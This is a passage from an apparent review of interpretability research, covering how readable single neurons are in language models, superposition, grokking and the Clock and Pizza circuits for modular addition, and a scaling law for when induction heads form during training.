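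A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why it matters whether researchers judge a neuron by its inputs or its output. It is active on prompts about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it mixes hacking with the Bible, but its output adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of the neuron's activations did not mention the name.

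Shone and Dunlap used this approach to answer three objections to reading single neurons. The first was that neurons mix unrelated concepts. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The second was that different layers represent concepts differently. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The third was that models spread facts over many neurons. They confirmed this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but found that the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

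The 1% cannot be compared with Goodfire's 90%. It is a share of cases rather than of neurons or poles, and a neuron that responds to two unrelated subjects passes if it adds the same word for both. A neuron's output is also simpler by construction, because the neuron can only add or subtract multiples of one vector. A tool that translates this vector into words may miss effects that no word expresses.

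A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons selected without extra training generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models' behaviour through neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in finetuned models. These results show that neurons can be useful for safety work, which doesn't require a complete account of the model.

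### The number of neurons needed per token

Goodfire's 2.9% result came from one model, so it couldn't show how the number of neurons needed changes with scale. inneratom-ai (2026) reported a test of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters in another LessWrong post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The test fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

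In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. That number also rose in the other three dense families, whose models use every MLP neuron on every token.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
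|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The families cover different ranges of size, which explains part of the variation. Each time the number of parameters doubles, the number of neurons grows by a factor of about 1.6 in Gemma 3 and 1.2 in Granite. In every family, the number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

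inneratom-ai also questioned how sparse Goodfire's model really is. Counting the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues had left intact, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brings this down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. inneratom-ai had not yet tried this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

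These results are consistent with the claim that individual neurons are readable, but they show that a neuron-by-neuron description of a large model's computation would still be long. At ten seconds per label, a person would need about 800 hours to read the labels of 286,000 neurons, for a single token. AI agents could read them much faster, but someone would still have to turn the result into an explanation that people can follow. The counts may be higher than necessary, because the strongest activations are not always the most important and another way of choosing neurons might need fewer.

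Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, had reached a similarly discouraging result with a different method. They ran 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 short Wikipedia passages, kept only the largest contributions to the residual stream, and measured how much the predictions changed. The error fell roughly in line with the share of the computation they kept, and they found no small part of it that accounted for most of the predictions. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, keeping 30% on average was enough to recover the most likely next token but not the full range of predictions. The share needed was higher for rarer words and often lower for longer contexts.

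Both studies found that accurate prediction takes a lot of internal activity, but they count different things. Kervadec and colleagues treated the output of a whole MLP block at one position as a single connection, so their result can't show whether a few neurons inside the block account for most of its effect. They also ranked connections by size alone, and their passages averaged only 20 words, which probably made the computation look denser than it would with longer texts. They cite an earlier estimate that a model can skip more than 95% of its MLP neurons on a given input with little damage.

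### Where superposition is likely

Clean neurons and superposition could exist in the same model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argued that well-trained transformers with no spare capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression much more because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP block has neurons and carries information from every earlier layer.

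Compression causes interference. Suppose *k* features are active in a stream with *d* dimensions, each along a random direction and with a strength of 1. A neuron that reads one feature also picks up a little of all the others, and the total interference is typically about

*√(k / d)*

In a stream with 4,000 dimensions, 40 active features would produce interference of about 0.1, small enough to ignore. With 4,000 active features, the interference would be about 1, as large as the signal. Linsefors argued that superposition in the neurons as well as the stream would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved.

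Storing features in superposition is easier than computing with them, but one toy model appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the model's advantage to unintended mixing of its inputs, and the advantage vanished once the researchers removed the mixing. This removes one apparent example of neurons computing in superposition, though the result doesn't establish what happens in a large model.

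If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's account of neurons could be largely correct while sparse autoencoders remain useful for the residual stream. But superposition would still complicate attempts to read how one neuron affects another, because the neurons' signals travel through that stream.

### Parameter components as a rival unit

Linsefors also cited evidence from parameter decomposition, which divides a model's weights instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the aim as finding components that add up to the model's original parameters. Each component should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed on any input. A component may include parts of several neurons, or part of an attention head.

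Linsefors noted that a later version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also from Goodfire, found fewer active components in MLP blocks than there were neurons. We would expect more components than neurons if those blocks packed many separate mechanisms into each neuron. However, the result comes from a small language model, and the count would also be low if the decomposition merged or missed mechanisms.

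Goodfire's May 2026 explainer on VPD gave MLP neurons as an example of units that often lack clean, interpretable roles. Five months later, Cammarata's essay argued nearly the opposite. Goodfire has not settled on a single unit since. Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, said on Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* to expect a suite of tools, with MLP blocks already fairly tractable and parameter decomposition used for attention. Neurons are more practical in one respect, because every model already has them, whereas VPD has to learn its components for each model.

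### How readable neurons combine

A complete list of readable neurons would describe what each one responds to and what it adds, but it would leave out attention heads and would not explain how the neurons work together. For example, the entry for the "John" neuron cannot show how the rest of the model distinguishes John the password cracker from John the evangelist.

The number of possible connections is far larger than the number of neurons. Going by inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which form nearly 900 billion pairs. Even the 286,000 needed on one token form about 40 billion. Leaving aside the rescaling between layers, the direct effect of an earlier neuron A on one of the two numbers that set a later neuron B's activation is

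*activation of A × (A's output vector · the vector B reads with)*

where the dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. As with the weights between transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large value does not prove that the connection does anything useful.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argued that this problem would remain even with a perfect set of features, because some of the weights between features would still be irrelevant or harmful side effects of compression. To study these weights, they trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how strongly it affected the output and whether it helped. Removing the interference could leave a much simpler network to read, but nobody has done this for a frontier model.

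Parts can also combine in ways that correct descriptions of each part do not predict. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two vectors that each steered a language model towards one task when added to its activations. Adding both steered it towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary neurons often behave this way.

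Some neuron circuits have nevertheless been small enough to follow. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons could control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. They also traced a neuron circuit for naming the capital of a given city's state. Cammarata's team has used AI agents to examine as many as 100,000 attribution graphs, which lets it look for connections that recur across prompts. Such connections will be hard to find if other tasks resemble those that Li and Subramani tested, where only about 4% of the neurons important to a typical prompt belonged to the circuit for its task.

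## Modular addition: a circuit watched from its first training step to its last

To follow a circuit through training, researchers need a task they understand completely and a network small enough to examine at every stage. The standard choice is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a modulus of 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

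The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs, because it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. Its embedding places each number *a* on a circle, at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, is the number of times one goes round the circle in counting from 0 to 113. The attention heads and the MLP block then add the angles of the two inputs, using identities from school trigonometry:

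*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*

*sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)*

The output weights compare the combined angle with the angle of each possible answer *c*:

*cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)*

The logit of *c* is approximately a weighted sum of these cosines over a few frequencies. The main network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

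Take 50 + 80. The ordinary sum is 130, so the right answer is 130 − 113 = 17. For *c* = 17, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, and the angle is exactly *k* full turns. The cosine is therefore 1 at every frequency. A wrong answer never quite reaches 1, but it can come close. At frequency 14, the answer 9 scores 0.998, which leaves almost no margin for error. Adding the other frequencies widens the gap. With equal weights for all five, the scores are:

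| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.4 |

The closest rivals to 17 are 1 and 33, which both score 2.6.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A sum of the five waves explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies badly hurt performance, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%, so the parts outside the circuit were slightly harmful. The researchers could also explain most of the MLP neurons, which the hand analysis of GPT-2 small did not cover. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula at a single frequency.

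### Measuring the circuit before it shows in test accuracy

Because Nanda and colleagues knew what the finished circuit looked like, they could search for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while a mechanism forms. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when researchers keep only the five key frequencies in its logits. It falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when researchers remove those five frequencies. It stays low while memorisation is enough to answer those pairs, and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

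These measures divided training into three phases:

- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was learning its examples without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The network's weights shrank sharply as it lost its memorised answers, and test loss suddenly dropped.

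The circuit therefore formed well before the jump in test accuracy. Until cleanup, the memorising parts were still adding wrong answers on unseen pairs.

Watching test accuracy alone would have missed thousands of epochs of change. But nobody could have used these measures as an early warning, because the five frequencies were not known until training had finished. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also tried a version that checks all 56 distinct frequencies, which doesn't require knowing the right ones but still assumes that the network will use waves. They could not predict when the jump would come. In five runs that differed only in their random seed, memorisation always ended at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

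Researchers can use some newer measures without knowing the algorithm. *Less is More* (2025) tracked the local dimension of a network's activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary around a given point. On the training data, this dimension rose for the first few thousand steps and then fell markedly in the runs that later grokked. Such a fall can indicate that a general solution is forming, but it doesn't show what that solution is.

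The long delay depends heavily on the training setup. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs, their networks generalised at once, but with 10% or 20% they had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) kept the data, architecture and regularisation the same and multiplied the initial weights by a constant. Raising the constant moved the networks smoothly from steady learning to grokking.

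Nanda and colleagues also found abrupt learning without a gap between training and test performance. They trained a network on a constant supply of new five-digit sums, and it learned individual digits of the answer in sudden steps. This setup is closer to how language models train, on large amounts of varied text, and some of their circuits, such as induction heads, also form suddenly.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

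Networks trained on the same task can learn different circuits. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They called the rotation algorithm the Clock and found another algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

A Pizza network also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both come to 4. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint between 6 and 10 lies towards 8, directly opposite. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line a midpoint is on. For one frequency, the two algorithms score an answer as follows:

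*Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))*

*Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))*

The extra factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, makes the Pizza unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the pairs add up to 8 and 10. Networks get round this by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

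A good fit to one algorithm can therefore be misleading. When Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles of this network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, but the Clock formula also explained about 75%. A researcher who didn't know about the Pizza algorithm might have taken that as rough confirmation of the Clock.

The architecture strongly influenced which algorithm appeared. The Clock needs to multiply its inputs together, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues mixed each head's learned attention pattern with a constant one:

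*attention used = rate × learned pattern + (1 − rate) × constant pattern*

Networks with a high attention rate tended to learn Clocks and those with a low rate Pizzas, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary was at a higher rate. Widening a network can therefore change its algorithm even if the task, the data and the attention rate stay the same, so a circuit diagram from a small model may not apply to a large one.

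Many networks had neither algorithm in a pure form. Among one-layer transformers that answered every test pair correctly, 34% had circular embeddings. In networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these solutions unexplained. The percentages depend on a strict definition of circularity and come from networks with partly disabled attention, so they don't show how common such solutions are in ordinary transformers. Still, the results show that we can't infer a network's circuit from its perfect accuracy, even on a fully understood task.

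### One family of solutions, different members

To test whether networks learn the same circuits, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained them on a broader set of tasks that involve combining the operations of mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network had to find the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. Modular addition is a special case, in which the operations are rotations of a 113-sided polygon.

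The researchers found one algorithm that covers all these tasks. The network looks up a matrix for each of the two operations and multiplies the matrices. It then scores every candidate *c* by

*trace(matrix of a × matrix of b × inverse of the matrix of c)*

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If *c* is right, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. A group usually has several sets of matrices that behave like its operations, and the basic ones are called irreducible representations. In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to one of them. Choosing five frequencies out of 56 means choosing five representations.

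Chughtai and colleagues examined seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds for each combination, and found this algorithm every time. But the networks used different representations. For the group of rearrangements of five objects, they trained 50 networks that differed only in their seed. Two of the six non-trivial representations turned up most often, and one never appeared. Most networks learned two representations, and some learned more. The modular-addition networks also varied in which frequencies they used. The network in Nanda and colleagues' main run used five, while networks trained from four other seeds used three or four each, mostly different ones.

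Chughtai and colleagues took the shared algorithm as evidence for weak universality and the differing representations as evidence against strong universality. For this task, researchers could list all the elements of the periodic table that Olah and colleagues had hoped for, but they could not predict which ones a new network would contain.

A preference for simplicity explains only part of the pattern. Networks learned representations with smaller matrices more often and earlier, but there were exceptions. Transformers learned fewer representations than plain multilayer perceptrons, although they had more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that a network's initial weights might be used to predict which representations it will learn, and left the idea for future work.

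### Efficiency under weight decay

If memorising and adding both give perfect answers on the training pairs, why does training replace one with the other? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, gave an answer based on weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights:

*total loss = prediction loss + strength of decay × ½ × (size of the weights)²*

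Even after a network gets every training example right, it can lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which means larger logits and usually larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights, and shifting weight to the more efficient circuit lowers the total loss. On this account, grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn.

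The account explains why the amount of data matters. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra example, while a circuit that adds correctly already handles it. Above some critical dataset size, generalising should therefore be more efficient. Varma and colleagues tested the claims about the two circuits separately. They gave the training pairs random answers so that the networks could only memorise. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that relied on the generalising circuit did not.

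They then predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if it continued training on a small enough subset of the same data. Nobody had reported this effect, which they called *ungrokking*. In their experiments, test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero once the subset was below a certain size. That size hardly changed with the strength of weight decay, as the theory also predicted. Near the critical size, they looked for networks that would settle on a mixture of the two circuits, and found at least six clear cases in 200 runs. The theory allowed for such mixtures but did not require them.

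Successfully predicting new behaviour is better evidence for an explanation than fitting known results. The account is still incomplete, because Varma and colleagues could not explain why the generalising circuit takes longer to learn. Other researchers have also seen grokking without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues attributed to some other pressure towards simple solutions from training itself.

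Efficiency also does not determine which generalising circuit appears. In Chughtai and colleagues' experiment, networks learned one four-dimensional representation more often than another, even though the less common one performed better for the same total weight. Varma and colleagues suspected that a network's random initial weights determine which of several circuits it finds, so training may not find the most efficient one.

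### Singular learning theory

In another explanation, a solution is simpler the less precisely its weights have to be set. This idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. At the end of training, changing some combinations of weights raises the loss, while changing others has no effect. The *local learning coefficient* measures how quickly the set of nearby weight settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings work about equally well.

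In symbols, let *V(ε)* be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum. When *ε* is small,

*V(ε) ≈ C × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m − 1)*

where *λ* is the local learning coefficient and *C* and *m* are constants. Suppose a network has two weights, *x* and *y*. If its loss is *x*² + *y*², the acceptable settings form a disc with an area of π*ε*, so *λ* is 1. If its loss is just *x*², then *y* can take any value. The acceptable settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √*ε*, and *λ* is ½. Demanding a match a hundred times closer shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the strip only by a factor of 10.

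Singular learning theory compares solutions by their free energy, where *n* is the number of training examples:

*free energy ≈ n × loss + λ × log n*

A solution with lower free energy is more probable given the data. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower *λ* is more probable once *n* is large enough.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) applied this to two-layer networks that learned addition modulo 53. They estimated the coefficient from the training data alone and averaged it over 100 seeds. The average rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs climbed. That fits the idea that a network moves from a complicated memorising solution to a simpler general one.

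The measurements support this idea more than the theory does. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, as in the experiment, the paper's formulas give a coefficient of at most about 27,000 for the memorising solution and about 81,000 for a typical generalising one. The idea predicts the opposite order. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first treats one layer as fixed, and Cullen and colleagues caution that the second may be too high for a trained network. Still, the formulas alone do not show that the general solution is simpler.

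The theory also concerns which solution is more probable given the data, whereas grokking happens when an optimiser moves from one solution to another while the data stay the same. Cullen and colleagues accept that how the two are connected is still an open question, and their theory does not predict when the optimiser will move.

Cullen and colleagues found that the final coefficient grew steadily with network width, even though networks of every width generalised. They inferred that a wide network does not simply contain a small network's solution plus spare neurons.

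### Why training finds waves

Efficiency and the learning coefficient compare solutions that already exist, so they do not explain why training produces sines and cosines. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) derived weights that solve the task in a simple network, but that does not guarantee that training will find them. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) analysed an account in which a network first fits its training data with features that hardly change from their random starting values, and only later learns features suited to the task. Weak regularisation can trigger this late change.

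*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) expressed a network's weights as a sum of waves and analysed how gradient training changes each wave. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticised an earlier analysis for using a description in waves, which already assumes that waves matter to the task. The paper instead started with the statistics of the training data, identified the largest terms they contribute to the gradient, and used these terms to explain why certain waves come to dominate.

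That largely explains why two-layer networks learn waves on this task, but not why a transformer learns Clock or Pizza, since attention affects the outcome there. Modular addition is also exceptionally regular, and the statistics of ordinary text provide no comparably simple starting point.

### Where one circuit ends and another begins

An explanation based on selection has to identify what training selects between. In the LessWrong post *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that this is the hard part. The post examines "circuit Darwinism", the view that circuits compete to survive gradient descent, and finds that the view's predictions change greatly with the exact definition of a circuit. The author argues that most of the confusion comes from deciding where a circuit's boundaries lie.

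Calculating a circuit's efficiency requires knowing how much of the network's weight belongs to it. Varma and colleagues measured this in separate networks that each relied on only one of the two circuits, so they never had to divide the weights of a network that contained both. The local learning coefficient describes all of a network's weights together, so researchers cannot use a fall in the coefficient to determine which circuit grew or shrank unless they have another way to tell the circuits apart.

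In modular addition, researchers can count whatever lies at the key frequencies as the general circuit and most of the rest as memorisation, but some cases are unclear. Zhong and colleagues found that each of the three main circles in a Pizza network had a companion, which handled the pairs of numbers that the main circle confused. The companions were still visible in the finished network but had little influence on its answers, and on their own they were right only 16.7% of the time. The researchers conjectured that the companions had formed to correct early mistakes and that weight decay had later made them nearly irrelevant. A history of how the circuit formed would therefore have to include the companions, even though a diagram of the finished circuit could reasonably omit them.

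Language models have no known equivalent of the key frequencies. Li and Subramani found that standard search methods disagree about which parts belong to a task's circuit, so any estimate of a circuit's efficiency would depend on the method. Varma and colleagues add that efficiency is less well defined in realistic models, where no single circuit fits all the training data. Such models also contain many circuits that differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning, whereas grokking depends on a clear gap between a group of inefficient circuits learned quickly and a group of efficient ones learned slowly.

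CarolusRenniusVitellius suggests working in the opposite direction, by defining a network's circuits as groups of parts that training strengthens and weakens together. The post calls this proposal incomplete. Modular addition would be a natural place to try it, since researchers already know which parts should grow together.

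## Induction heads: predicting when a circuit will form

Induction heads, the kind of attention head that helps GPT-2 small detect a repeated name, are the central part of a circuit that researchers can detect in language models with a simple test at any checkpoint. Transformers with two or more layers normally develop these heads early in training. They are therefore a good case for asking whether anyone can predict when a circuit will form, which Nanda and colleagues could not do for modular addition.

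### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A B. An induction head makes C more likely to come next, because C followed B last time. To do this, the head must find a token that came after a B. But an attention head searches using the contents of the residual stream at each position, and at first the stream at C holds only C.

A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer supplies the missing information. It attends from every position to the one before and copies that token's identity forward, so the stream at C also records "preceded by B". At the final B, the induction head attends to C because of this record and raises C's logit. The induction head has to be in a later layer because it reads what the previous-token head has written, so ordinary one-layer transformers don't form induction heads.

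The rule works for any tokens, so researchers can test for it with random sequences that the model can't have memorised. They feed the model a random sequence twice in a row and calculate each head's prefix-matching score:

*score = average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence*

For the sequence A B C D A B C D, a head's score is its average attention from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and so on. If the four attention weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the head scores 0.8. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) used sequences of 128 tokens, for which chance is about 0.008, and counted a head as an induction head if it scored above 0.3. The score measures only where a head attends, so a head could score highly and still fail to promote the right token.

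### The abrupt change early in training

Researchers have known since 2022 that these heads appear suddenly. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a short window early on, and a small bump in the training loss marked the same window. The models also became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured it as

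*in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token*

A more negative score means that the extra 450 tokens of context helped more.

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear at the same time, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to shift when the heads could form. As Barez and colleagues explain, the modification built the previous-token head's contribution into the attention computation, so the circuit needed only one layer. One-layer models then gained in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and the abrupt change came earlier in deeper models. Removing induction heads from small models also greatly reduced in-context learning.

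Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They had strong causal evidence for small models without MLP blocks, but for large models their evidence was mainly correlational.

They also did not explain the timing. Their models formed induction heads after 1 to 3 billion tokens, while a later study found a range of 64 million to 2 billion.

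### A law for the emergence point

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) attribute much of that variation to two settings that engineers choose before training, batch size and context size. Batch size is the number of text sequences a model processes before each weight update, and context size is the number of tokens in each sequence.

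The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on 1 billion tokens of English web text. Most had two layers and 50 million parameters, and the others had 125 or 350 million. With the smallest model, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 at a context size of 1,024, and the context size from 4 to 2,048 at a batch size of 16. They also included six models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

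For each model, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head over training and fitted three straight lines to the curve: a flat start, a rise and a plateau. They defined the emergence point as the place where the rise begins. Across the 35 models that formed induction heads, the number of updates *U* before this point depended on batch size *B* and context size *C*:

*U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)*

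The numerator is about 574,000. With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the denominator is about 2.79 × 73.5, or 205, so the heads should begin to form after about 2,800 updates. Each update uses 16 × 1,024 tokens, which makes a total of about 46 million. Making the batch 32 times as large, or 512, cuts the number of updates by nearly three-quarters, to about 780, but raises the number of tokens about ninefold, to about 407 million.

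The number of parameters had no detectable effect on the number of updates needed, but the estimate doesn't rule out a modest one. A model 100 times as large could need anywhere from about half as many updates to about 1.8 times as many.

### How accurate the law is

The law's predicted token counts had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed counts, but this overstates its accuracy. The researchers calculated both counts by multiplying the number of updates by the same batch and context sizes, so the counts would correlate somewhat even if the predicted updates were poor. In a harder test, they fitted the law to 28 of the models at a time and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. The law explained 77% to 93% of the variation. Even this test was not fully independent, because all six Pythia models share one batch size and one context size, and some could be used to fit the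 law while others were used to test it.

Aoyama and colleagues also ran six combinations of settings with three random seeds each. The table compares the law with the averages:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates predicted by the law | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
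| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The law gets the scale right, but the benefit of larger batches and contexts levels off sooner than it predicts. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 should have cut the updates needed by 40%, but cut them by only 16%. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 should have cut them by 35%, but cut them by about 11%. Extrapolated to the much larger batches of frontier training, the law would probably predict that induction heads form earlier than they do. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts could delay the heads because the right token becomes harder to find.

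The law also has no term for the learning rate, which Aoyama and colleagues kept the same in all the runs they trained. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) found that a higher learning rate made induction heads form sooner in Pythia models that continued training on text with added repetition. In the same experiments, the delay before the heads formed shrank with batch size to the power of 0.33, close to the law's 0.37.

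### Checks on other models

For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context size of 2,048, the law predicts that induction heads will form after about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reports that they emerge in these models at around step 1,000.

The two figures measure different things. The law estimates when the induction score of the best single head at each checkpoint starts to rise. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the scores of the top 2% of heads at eight checkpoints, so their date comes later, when a group of heads already scores highly. Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so neither method can date the change precisely. But Dong found that induction scores in six Pythia models were still at their baseline at step 512, which suggests that the law's estimate is somewhat early for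 these models.

Fittschen and colleagues' experiments are a more independent check of the law, because their models were not used to fit it and had a different architecture and tokenizer. The models had 127 million parameters and were trained with a batch size of 8 and a context size of 2,048. For these settings, the law predicts that induction heads form after about 2,350 updates, or 39 million tokens. The ordinary models formed them between about 15 and 30 million words, or roughly 21 to 42 million tokens.

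The comparison is less favourable for OLMo 1B, an open model trained with about as many tokens per update as Pythia. The law predicts that the rise starts before 1 billion tokens, earlier than the first public checkpoint. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) dated the induction circuit to about 23 billion tokens, using a stricter test that required a head to attend to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as to the others. The heads may have started forming early and strengthened slowly, but nobody can check this without earlier checkpoints. The first sign of a circuit can appear long before most of it is in place.

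### The data needed for the heads to form

The law applies only if induction heads form, which depends on repetition in the training text. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer never formed them, because passages that short rarely contain a repeated pair of tokens.

The researchers described repetition with two numbers. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already appeared earlier in the context. *Reliability* is how often a repeated token has the same successor as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the last F. Two of the four repeats are therefore reliable, so the reliability is 0.5.

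They then trained 60 small models on artificial text that imitated the word pairs of web text but had a chosen frequency and reliability. Induction heads formed above a fairly clear boundary, which was approximately

*reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378*

Induction heads need a reliability of about 0.37 to form if a tenth of the tokens are repeats, and about 0.20 if half are. Reliability matters more than frequency, since heads never formed at a reliability of 0.1, even when 90% of the tokens were repeats. This makes sense because copying whatever followed a token last time is useful only if the same token tends to follow it again.

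The boundary does not transfer directly to natural text. In the web text that the researchers used, 64-token passages had an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07, far below the boundary, yet models trained on such passages formed induction heads. One likely reason is that repetition is uneven in natural text, whereas the artificial text repeated itself at a uniform rate. A recipe or a list of names may repeat itself constantly while most passages hardly repeat at all, so models may learn the circuit from the repetitive passages even though the averages are low.

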